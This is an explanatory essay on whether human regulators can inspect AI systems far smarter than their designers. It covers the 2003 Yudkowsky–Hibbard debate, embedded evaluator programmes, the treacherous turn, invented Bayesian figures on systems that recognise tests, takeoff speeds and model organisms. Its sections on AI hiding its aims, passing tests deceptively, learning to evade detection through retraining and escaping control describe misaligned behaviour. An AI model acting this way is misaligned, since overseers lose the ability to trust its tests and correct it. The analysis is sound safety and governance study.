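# Can human regulators inspect an AI that has become far smarter than its designers?

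## What the question asks and where it came from

Inspecting an AI system means examining it to establish whether it is safe. Governments already inspect reactors, aircraft and medicines, and many people want them to inspect AI too. But an AI system, unlike these, may become smarter than its inspectors. Suppose regulators examine and approve an early, simple system, and its developers then build a far more capable one, whether or not they base it on the first. The question is whether the regulators learned anything about the successor from the first inspection, and whether they could trust the results if they inspected the successor in the same way.

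These questions can have different answers, but people often confuse them when arguing about AI inspection. A result carries over if what inspectors found true of the early version is still true of the successor. A method carries over if a technique that worked on the early version still gives correct answers when inspectors use it on the successor.

Suppose an inspector reads a sample of the short computer programs an AI system writes, checks each line for deliberately hidden faults, and finds none. The system's successor writes longer and cleverer programs. It may have begun to hide faults that the inspector can still catch by reading line by line, in which case the method still works even though the earlier finding is no longer true. Or the successor may still hide no faults, but write programs so intricate that the inspector would miss one, so nobody can confirm that the earlier finding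 is still true.

If changes to an AI only make earlier inspection results out of date, regulators can inspect every new version before they allow it, and legislators can write rules on modified models that require this. If the inspection methods also stop working, regulators who inspect a new version will certify it without learning anything about it. Some writers think the methods are bound to fail once a system becomes smarter than its inspectors. Others expect gradual development and better tools to keep inspection workable.

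### What an inspector can examine

An inspector can start with the design and the training process, looking at the code, the data and, above all, what the training rewarded. For a simple system, this shows what the developers were trying to make and which bad habits the training might have encouraged, but not what the system actually learned.

Testing behaviour is more direct. Testers put the system in chosen situations and record what it does. A simple system with a narrow job meets few kinds of situation, so testers can cover most of them, and it cannot detect that it is being tested. Even then, the tests have to check the right things. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps without a human prompt at each one) that books a flight.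 Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When a weak model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text is likely to give a fair account of how it reached its answer, and a reader may spot a bad plan before the model acts on it. Finally, inspectors can look at a model's internals, the numbers that pass through its neural network as it works. Interpretability is the study of what a network computes inside. In very small networks, researchers have traced particular computations from input to output, which is about as close as anyone has come to seeing directly how a network works.

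Inspectors now combine these approaches. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, announced in November 2026 that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can elicit such subversion, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model come too late for some of the worst dangers, because a model can do harm inside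 the company long before its release.

According to ITPro, OpenAI's outside assessors may receive source code, training data, technical documentation and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. People wrote the source code and other people can read it, but it describes how to train the network, and the network's behaviour comes from that training. The training procedure gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts each of the network's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for many examples. Nobody chose those numbers, and no comments explain what they are for, so an inspector who has the checkpoint can run the model, copy it and measure every number in it, and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

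"Smarter than its designers" also needs care, because an AI's abilities do not all improve together. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing else. Today's models can do far more, but their abilities are still uneven. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That autumn the data company Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models (the most capable of their time) on 600 expert-selected chemistry questions. On average the models got about half of them right, and the best got roughly two thirds, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. So the capability gap, meaning how much more able the inspected system is than its inspector, has no single size. A model that is mediocre at chemistry could still be well ahead of its inspectors in the few skills that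 matter for inspection, such as how well it hides faults compared with how well they find them, or how well it recognises tests compared with how well they disguise them.

### The exchange of 2003

An early and unusually clear version of the dispute took place on two internet mailing lists in May 2003. It started from *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for an AI that would stay benevolent as it improved itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, expected any regulations Congress adopted to be unworkable. He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he thought would be most likely to get safety right.

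Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, thought this was naive about power. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that corporations and governments would own the largest AI systems and build them to seek profit or military advantage. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, listing six assumptions he saw behind the proposal and rejecting all of them. One was that government workers can look at an AI design and tell whether it is safe. He also wrote that he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them unaided. If that is true of the person building the system, an official with a checklist is in an even worse position. Hibbard answered that the public already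 expects government workers to judge the design and operation of nuclear power plants. The comparison is partly fair, because officials can learn a difficult technology and rely on the engineers who submit the design. But those engineers understand their reactor, and Yudkowsky was worried about people who reach AI through sheer computing power without understanding what they have made.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the lists, said on 23 May that the key point was how fast AI would arrive. In a soft takeoff, AI becomes superhuman gradually, over years, which leaves time for regulation and careful review. In a hard takeoff, the jump is sudden; Goertzel pictured a radical insight in design followed by one system rapidly improving itself. He expected something "semi-hard", which did not reassure him. Durant Schoon had already written that no regulatory guidelines would help if the ascent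 were rapid.

Hibbard expected a soft takeoff, with years or decades between the first intelligent machines and what he called the singularity, when machine intelligence rises very quickly to very high levels. He thought that hard technical problems would remain and that a machine would need long experience to acquire good judgement. He also addressed the objection that AI systems would design others that no human regulator could understand. He answered that people could trust safe AI systems to design their successors and verify the safety of each other's designs. In effect, he conceded that human inspection would stop working at some point and that AI systems would have to take it over.

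Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, which he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet been able to give. Hibbard proposed one on 29 May, while admitting that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second (his guess was 10^15). Such a machine must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the only thing its learning rewards at the start. A separate program, trained with the help of experts on human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

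Hibbard sketched two ways to enforce this. The strict one reserved powerful learning machines for a government project modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, with exemptions for mundane uses. The looser one also licensed private projects if they accepted inspectors embedded in their design teams. It would be up to the designers to convince the inspectors that their design complied, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design. Hibbard thought enforcement was necessary only until the singularity, after which it would become the responsibility of the AI systems themselves. He listed ways the plan could fail, including a project that reached human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of his threshold.

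Hibbard's inspectors would thus have examined only the design and the training process. He stopped there because, as he had written earlier in the month, people can control only an intelligent machine's basic values and the accuracy of its model of the world, not its thoughts. He held that values and intelligence are independent, so the same values could drive a machine of any intelligence. In effect, he expected that if the inspectors got the values right in the early version, those values would still be right in the successor. He acknowledged that values might drift a little as AI systems designed new systems, and that nothing could absolutely guarantee against this, but he trusted that keeping human happiness in the loop would limit the drift.

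Yudkowsky attacked this bet in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply the next day. A machine that learns to seek the outward signs of happiness could satisfy itself with drugged humans, or with immense numbers of tiny mannequins that display the same signs. The flawed design would "appear to work" as long as the machine lacked the physical ability to replace humans or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

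An inspection can go wrong in two different ways. If a machine is too weak to do harm and is hiding nothing, inspectors observe its good conduct accurately, but their finding may no longer hold once it gains power. If a machine is biding its time, it behaves well because it has worked out that this is to its advantage, so its conduct misleads inspectors however carefully they repeat their observations.

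Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which human happiness means family, food, freedom and meaningful work, rather than chase surface signs of happiness. He compared this to the way a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He added that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any concrete definition of values. They returned to the point in a later thread, *Two draft papers*, arguing over whether such a machine could tell a human from a smiley face. In the messages of May 2003, neither proposed a test an inspector could run on the weak system to find out which of them was right about the strong one.

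### Who inspects frontier models now

Some AI developers have invited outside inspectors to work in their offices, though no law requires it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was receiving access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team has six members and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on narrower terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees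 and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Governments play a smaller part than Hibbard had in mind. The American institute, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. Hibbard's burden of proof has a rough parallel in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators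 try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims. But Hibbard's inspectors could have kept a project from getting its licence, whereas the companies that let in today's outside evaluators can limit their access and disregard their findings.

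## The view that inspection fails once the system outgrows its inspectors

Some writers think outside evaluators could not adequately inspect an AI much smarter than they are, even if they had everything they lack today, including full access, the right to publish whatever they find and the power to refuse a licence. The best known of these writers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Hibbard in 2003, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

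People who hold this view give three reasons. A weak system with bad aims can behave just like one with good aims. People cannot judge a plan that they could not have thought of. And the methods people develop on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. These reasons do not imply that safe AI is impossible. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that people could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

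### Same conduct, different reasons

In 2003 Yudkowsky warned Hibbard that a flawed design would seem to work while the machine was weak. An AI system's behavior depends on its options as well as its aims, so a system that can achieve its aims only by pleasing people will please them, whatever those aims are.

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) replaced the tiny mannequins of that exchange with smiling faces. In his example, engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then give a powerful AI the goal of producing whatever the network classifies as a smile. Once the AI is superintelligent and can build objects molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, because the network classifies those as smiles too.

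Hibbard had already replied to a draft that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006. In a message of 5 June, he wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any person, and tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the example self-contradictory because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

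Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, a blog post from the same year as the chapter, replied that Hibbard had treated two abilities as one. Any computer can detect that the two pictures differ. Deciding which new pictures count as smiles is harder, because examples alone never settle it. Suppose the engineers label three smiles "yes" and a handful of frowns, cats, boats and cars "no". A rule that counts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley faces. Neither the training nor a test with similar pictures can therefore show which rule the machine has learned.

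More examples do little to narrow down the rules a network could learn. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule assigns yes or no to each of them, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each newly labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a million pictures subtract only a million from the exponent 2^65,536. A network learns anything useful only because its design and training favour some rules over others, and those may not be the rules the engineers intended.

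Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story that he could not trace to a source and that may not be true. US Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In the story, the researchers inspected the network competently by testing it on photographs it had never seen, but their result held only for photographs taken under the same conditions.

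Hibbard could still say that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky answers that this knowledge would not change its goal. In a passage from 2011, he complains that even competent programmers picture an AI as a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and refuses to follow it if the results look wrong. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, quotes this passage and takes Hibbard's side. He points out that designers could make the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans seem to depart from their intentions. Yudkowsky had agreed that such a check was a good idea, but warned that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why it would not have to consult them about the rewiring first. He thinks the disaster happens only if the machine ranks efficiency above everything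 else, and that designers could easily rank it lower.

That is a fair answer for a machine whose designers write its priorities down. Today's developers produce a network's priorities by training it, so an inspector would have to find out whether training had made the system put the check above the goal, or had only made it ask permission while it is weak. Hibbard was right that recognising faces would be the easy part, and current models do it well, but an inspector cannot infer from accurate recognition what the system will pursue.

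The machine in this example deceives nobody, but a reader commenting on *Magical Categories* pointed out that a machine able to plan ahead would have a reason to. It could manufacture far more smiles later than it could get from its programmers now, so it would behave well mainly to fool them into leaving it alone.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called the treacherous turn, in which an AI with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, and turns on them without warning once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom also argued that experience might mislead the AI's developers. For years they might see smarter systems cause fewer accidents and reasonably conclude that still smarter systems would be safer. The trend would be real, but it would end once a system was capable enough to gain from turning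 on people.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes to an inspection. The numbers that follow are invented. Before the test, the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is safe. A safe system passes 99% of the time. An unsafe system that is too simple to recognise a test passes only 10% of the time. The inspector's confidence after a pass is the share of all passes that come from safe systems:

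(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.495 ÷ 0.545 ≈ 91%

If an unsafe system recognises the test and behaves well throughout, so that it passes 95% of the time, the probability that a system that passes is safe falls to 0.495 ÷ 0.970, or about 51%. The inspector has then learned almost nothing from the same result. The table also shows a case in which half of all unsafe systems recognise the test, and gives the inspector's confidence after a failure.

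| Kind of unsafe system (all numbers invented) | How often it passes | Confidence that the system is safe after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the test | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| Half of such systems recognise it | 52.5% | 65% | 2% |
| Recognises the test | 95% | 51% | 17% |

Repeating the test does not help much if the system recognises tests. If the tests were independent, two passes would make an inspector of simple systems 99% confident that a system was safe, but an inspector of systems that recognise tests would need ten passes to reach 60%. Even that figure is optimistic, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. The formula also does not account for why an unsafe system passes. The early smiling-face machine would pass about as often as a safe one because it could do nothing else, so a pass would leave the inspector close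 to the original 50% even without deception.

Critics can dispute the numbers in two places, one of which is the starting 50%. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), notes that the most advanced models learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed people, the explanation has usually been ordinary. They flatter users because that keeps people using them, which makes money for the company. If training on human writing seldom produces bad aims, an inspector can start at 90% or higher, and it matters less that a test adds little. But then most of the inspector's confidence comes from beliefs about training rather than from the inspection.

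The 95% figure is the other place where the argument can be challenged. An unsafe system must hide its aims almost perfectly before a pass becomes useless as evidence, and it is unlikely to acquire bad aims and the skill to hide them at the same time. Until it could hide them well, it would fail some tests. Even in the last row of the table, one failure cuts the inspector's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 17%. Inspectors who test often during development therefore have a fair chance of catching such a system early. Researchers can also measure how often current models recognise tests.

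Yudkowsky considers a version of this reply in *AGI Ruin*. He accepts that researchers could provoke a dangerous behaviour in a weak system to study it. For this to be enough, he says, they would have to predict every problem that will appear later, provoke each one early, and find cures that still work in the more powerful system. His rough guess is that if deception appears about as early as the typical problem of superintelligence, about half of the others will appear only after it does. Inspectors would have to look for those in systems that can already deceive them.

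### Outputs beyond judgement

The second argument is that judging a system's plans stops working, as judging its aims does, even if the AI is completely honest. Inspectors might turn to plans because they could check them without knowing the system's aims, just as an engineer can check an architect's drawings without knowing what the architect wants.

This view builds on a point usually credited to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer. Someone who could predict every move the strongest chess engine would make could play those moves and be as strong as the engine. So nobody who plays worse than the engine can predict all its moves. The same reasoning applies to any agent and any skill, so an inspector who could predict exactly what a smarter system would do in every situation would be just as smart as the system.

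Inspectors who cannot predict an AI's plan might still understand it once they see it, and most would be content with that. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people will often fail at this too. The AI's plan is valuable because it relies on facts about the world that people do not know, and without those facts they cannot work out all the consequences of its steps. If they can work out every consequence, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field, and they had little need for its plan.

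Yudkowsky compares the problem to inspecting an air conditioner's design in the thirteenth century. An engineer of that time could study a complete and accurate design and still not see why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody then knew. He also could not predict with confidence what else it would do. He might check that each pipe was sound and that the parts fitted together without learning whether the gas in the pipes was poisonous. All this could happen even if the designer hid nothing. Inspection would be harder still if the designer wanted to deceive him, and Yudkowsky notes that people cannot rule out every trick even in a plan by an untrustworthy human of their own intelligence.

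One reply is that people who cannot predict a strong chess engine's moves can still predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this distinction, as Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. They decline to forecast the steps by which a superintelligence would defeat humanity, which they consider a "hard call", and claim to know only the outcome, as one knows that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without following its molecules. If they can predict disaster without knowing the moves, then not knowing the moves should not by itself stop an inspector from predicting safety.

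The reply is sound, but it requires knowledge that an inspector would struggle to get. People can predict that the engine will win because its programmers gave it the aim of winning and because it has won a huge number of games in which losing would have done no harm. An inspector who knew that a superintelligence had good aims, and had watched it act on them many times with real power, could trust its plans without understanding them. But the inspector is still trying to discover its aims, and its conduct while weak is poor evidence of them. So the reply depends on an answer to the smiling-faces problem.

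A better reply is that inspectors do not have to follow every plan. Some outputs, such as a solved sudoku, are far easier to check than to produce. Regulators could restrict a powerful system to these outputs and forbid it to act on any others. They would give up many of its benefits, but they could still use it.

Yudkowsky thinks restrictions of this sort would be useless, because some other developer would build an unrestricted system within months or years. He does not claim that they would be unsafe. He wants the first powerful AI to perform a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and his claim that people could not check the AI's output applies only to acts of that size. As a rough indication of the scale, he gives the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, though he says he does not recommend it.

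So the argument depends on an assumption about politics as well as one about intelligence. If nobody can stop reckless developers, a careful developer may have to trust plans that no human can follow. A government that could enforce the same restrictions on everyone would not have to trust such plans. Yudkowsky doubts that any government could enforce them for long, because suitable chips are widespread and better algorithms keep reducing the number a project needs. He may be right that enforcement would fail, but that would not show that inspectors would misjudge the outputs they allowed.

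### No second attempt

Engineers seldom get a new technology right at first, so they build it, watch it fail, and find out why. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this will not be possible with superintelligence. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so its makers can survive their mistakes. After that point, a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with what its makers intended) would succeed if it tried to kill them. The makers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods must work after it, and if they fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

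Adler's review uses the book's comparison with space probes. No laboratory can fully reproduce a landing on Mars, and NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander there, apparently because conditions differed from those its engineers had prepared for. The lander cost more than a hundred million dollars, but NASA could pay for another probe. Rocket scientists also have exact theories of how their machines move, whereas nobody has an exact theory of how an AI's aims change as it grows more capable.

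The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, uses an analogy to argue that imitating the dangerous conditions in advance is not an adequate test. Bob's co-workers are thinking of making him dictator of their country. As a precaution, they first make him mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or deny him the job, so he has never had the option that matters, which is to order an army to intimidate parliament.

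The testers could try to convince a weak AI that it really does have the army, but the AI they are worried about is not gullible enough to believe them. To apply the results to that AI, they would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more intelligent. Even if they had a theory that fit everything they had observed in the laboratory, they could test it fully only by giving a powerful AI a real chance to betray them. If the AI has designed its own successor, the results are even harder to apply, because the successor's internals will probably differ from those the inspectors studied.

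Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect good laboratory results to close this gap. In the supplement's example, aliens offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which have predicted almost everything they have measured, apart from a few oddities such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that error, despite an enormous number of successful predictions. Refusing would be right, because Newton's laws fail near the speed of light. The supplement adds that a real regulator probably could not tell that it should refuse.

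According to an earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), regulators would instead need several independent teams to understand existing systems in detail before anyone received a licence to build a more capable one. The teams could prove their understanding by predicting strange, as yet unobserved failures, or by hand-writing programs that do some of what trained networks do. Without that understanding, regulators would hear one company boast that its AI rarely says anything offensive and another that its AI cannot yet deceive people, and would be unable to tell whether either fact mattered.

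Most critics accept that an unrecoverable failure would differ from other failures. They disagree about how much the last safe test differs from the first dangerous use. Collier argues that the book's argument depends on existing systems being so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, she says, people will get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky denied that his argument depends on a fast takeoff. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that her wording was too extreme, but maintained that the book's story requires a fairly radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

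Even if AI improves in small steps, some system will be the first that could rebel and win. Small steps do make the previous system a much better guide to that one, but how much better depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A skill such as writing software may improve gradually from one version to the next, in which case inspectors can learn a good deal about the next version by testing the current one. A decision to rebel might not change gradually. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of winning has good reason to wait for better odds if people would shut it down after a failed attempt. If every such system waits, inspectors will see no warning until the end, even though capability rose smoothly. If some are impatient or misjudge their chances, they will try too early and fail, and people will get the warnings that Collier expects.

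No experiment has settled this. In a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book's position admits he can say little more than that testing someone who cannot take over is obviously different from testing someone who can, and he calls the dispute a brute difference in intuition. A commenter on *The Problem* thinks three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not resolved, including what happens before the first superhuman system.

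The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more limited objection in the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Defenders of the book had explained that it calls present research insufficient, whereas critics often claim it calls the research irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that the research is insufficient, given that researchers will also have help from near-human AI and perhaps extra time. His point weakens the book's certainty more than its argument. Yudkowsky and Soares have given reasons to doubt a method that nobody can test in the conditions that matter, but they haven't shown that it will fail.

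Some critics deny that the first failure would be fatal. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* claims that humanity can survive a superintelligence with the wrong aims, and people could then learn from it and try again. Others hope to detect a bad system early and switch it off before it can escape. Adler answers that the plan for switching it off would then have to work the first time. He is torn, though, because it seems to him that extra safeguards ought to make some difference. They probably would, since two safeguards with different weaknesses are better than one, even if nobody has tested either against a superintelligence. But safeguards can share a weakness that only a much smarter system would find, and then the second adds little.

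### Which arguments attack the result and which the method

According to the smiling-faces argument, a good inspection result for a weak system does not show that the system will be safe once it is powerful. The argument holds only if a system's aims can be wrong without affecting its behaviour while it is weak, and greater power then reveals the difference. The treacherous turn is also an objection to the inspection method, because behavioural tests would no longer distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. It requires an AI that plans ahead, can usually tell a test from a real opportunity, and slips up too rarely for inspectors to notice.

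Vinge's point and the air conditioner example are objections only to judging a system by its outputs. Inspectors could understand the early version's outputs, and what they learned about that version may still be true of its successor. The argument is a reason to give up on inspection only if people must use outputs they cannot check.

The one-attempt argument is that the inventors of an inspection technique could not know whether it works on a superintelligence, even if it would work perfectly, because they could have tested it only on weaker systems. The argument holds only if a failure would be irreversible and the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one in some way that the technique depends on.

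## The view that gradual development keeps inspection possible

Optimists reply that the last safe system and the first dangerous one could be very similar. If developers improve AI in small steps, each new system will be only slightly more capable than the last one inspectors approved, and they will have better tools and more experience by the time they inspect it.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (giving AI the aims its makers intend), took this view in a 2023 interview. He said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and doubted that anyone did. But he thought people could start by aligning the next generation of models, which is a much easier problem.

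### The argument by small steps

The optimists' case has the form of what mathematicians call induction. They prove that something is true of every whole number by showing that it is true of 1 and that, whenever it is true of one number, it is also true of the next. Applied to inspection, the argument runs:

- Inspectors can judge the first version correctly.
- Each version differs only slightly from the one before it.
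- Inspectors and their tools improve between versions.
- So inspectors can judge every version correctly.

If gradual development keeps inspection possible, nobody has to know in advance how to inspect a superintelligence. But opponents reject different parts of the argument. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can properly judge even today's models, because nobody understands in detail what the networks compute. People who expect a hard takeoff deny that the steps in capability will stay small. Others say that inspectors cannot keep improving, because human brains do not. People who fear a treacherous turn can accept all the premises and still reject the conclusion, since a system only slightly more capable than the last may be the first to work out that it should hide its aims.

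After enough small improvements, an AI could be as far above its inspector as a person is above a mouse, even though it sounds reasonable that an inspector who can judge one version can judge a slightly better one. The paradox of the heap goes wrong in a similar way. If one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either, which is false.

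The comparison is not quite fair, because inspectors improve along with the systems, so what matters is which improves faster. Suppose inspectors can at first handle a system 50% more capable than the first version. Each version is 10% more capable than the last, and the inspectors' reach grows by 8% between versions. (These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure either quantity so neatly.) After *n* new versions, the inspectors' reach divided by the system's capability is

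1.5 × (1.08 ÷ 1.10)^n

The ratio of the inspectors' reach to the AI's capability stays above 1 through the 22nd successor and falls below 1 at the 23rd. Each successor is 10% more capable than the one before, so the inspectors could not tell from the size of the step that they had fallen behind. If their reach grew by at least 10% each time, they would never fall behind.

Small steps can also come too quickly for inspectors to keep up. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, compares progress to Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still steep. Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A six-month inspection would be useful at the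 start of that period, but near the end its findings might be out of date by the time they were ready.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting AI to improve in small steps in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that because developers are always trying to make AI as useful as they can, someone will probably build a nearly as useful system before anyone builds an extremely useful one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be far faster than growth of 3% a year, at which an economy takes more than twenty years to double.

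Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in 2021. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting sharp jumps is that human brains differ little from those of other primates, yet only humans developed advanced technology. Christiano thinks this comparison misleads, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make every version useful. A commenter on his essay suggested that a jump could come from a new algorithm that solves some crucial problem in far fewer steps. Christiano said he knew of no such case with a large economic effect, and his view would change a lot if such cases were common.

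AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. Large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI, though it considers the question open. This makes small steps a reasonable starting assumption, but it does not show whether inspectors can keep up with them.

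### Early failures as lessons

Gradual development would also give inspectors a chance to see things go wrong while the damage is small. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano agrees that people will get no second attempt at alignment, but he thinks it is wrong to say that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before the first. Researchers can already build small models that show alignment failures, and they can set standards for understanding a network's internals and see that their current understanding falls short.

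He also disagrees that a superintelligence would arrive in a world that weaker AI had hardly changed. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with molecular machines, he expects other systems to have either killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research. Developers would also keep training and correcting a system as its intelligence gradually rose, so they would not have to hope that good conduct learned at a low level of intelligence survived a sudden leap.

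Another defender of gradual progress, writing on a forum, expects people to get more than one attempt at aligning AI, as Collier does in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He compares AI to bridges. When one falls, engineers learn from it and build the next one better. His example is the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The failure of alignment was obvious and public, and people could learn from it without first going through an AI takeover.

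But failures like Grok's are easy to notice because the system is not trying to hide them. Christiano argues that systems could not hide much of their ability, because training rewards impressive work and so would work against any system that held back while waiting for a chance to cause trouble. Inspectors should therefore see a system that does something slightly less impressive before they see one that can design molecular machines.

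This argument is good for abilities but does not cover aims. A system that does its best work and conceals only what it wants loses no reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change. Christiano himself accepts that, past some level of capability, systems with many different motives would all behave well in training, because an AI that performs badly there will lose its influence over the world. Gradual training could thus give inspectors a fairly accurate picture of a system's abilities but leave them with a poor understanding of its motives.

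Correcting the failures that inspectors see could make this worse. Suppose developers train 1,000 systems, of which 900 are sound, 90 have a flaw that inspection reveals, and 10 have a flaw that it misses. (These numbers are invented too.) If the developers throw away the 90, they are left with 910 systems, of which 10, or about 1%, are flawed. If they instead retrain the 90 until they pass, the retraining might cure 60 and teach the other 30 to avoid detection. All 1,000 systems would then pass, and 40 of them, or 4%, would be flawed.

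Correcting failures has still helped, because they started with 100 flawed systems. But there are now four times as many hidden flaws as before, and the inspectors' perfect results would make the problem look solved. Discarding flawed systems avoids this, but large models are expensive to train, so developers will often prefer to retrain them. They could limit the damage by keeping some tests out of the retraining and using them only to check whether it worked.

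Yudkowsky's related worry was that deception, once it appears, would hide the other problems from researchers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, in systems too weak to do much harm. If they fail to solve it, people die whatever the other problems are, and if they succeed, they can see the other problems and work on them. So he thinks that deception hiding the other problems hardly changes the overall odds.

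The reply works if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly think they have, the system will mislead them as they study the remaining problems. Researchers can partly check this by planting a hidden flaw in a system, called a model organism, and seeing whether inspectors find it. This tests the inspectors fairly only if the planted flaws resemble those that training produces on its own.

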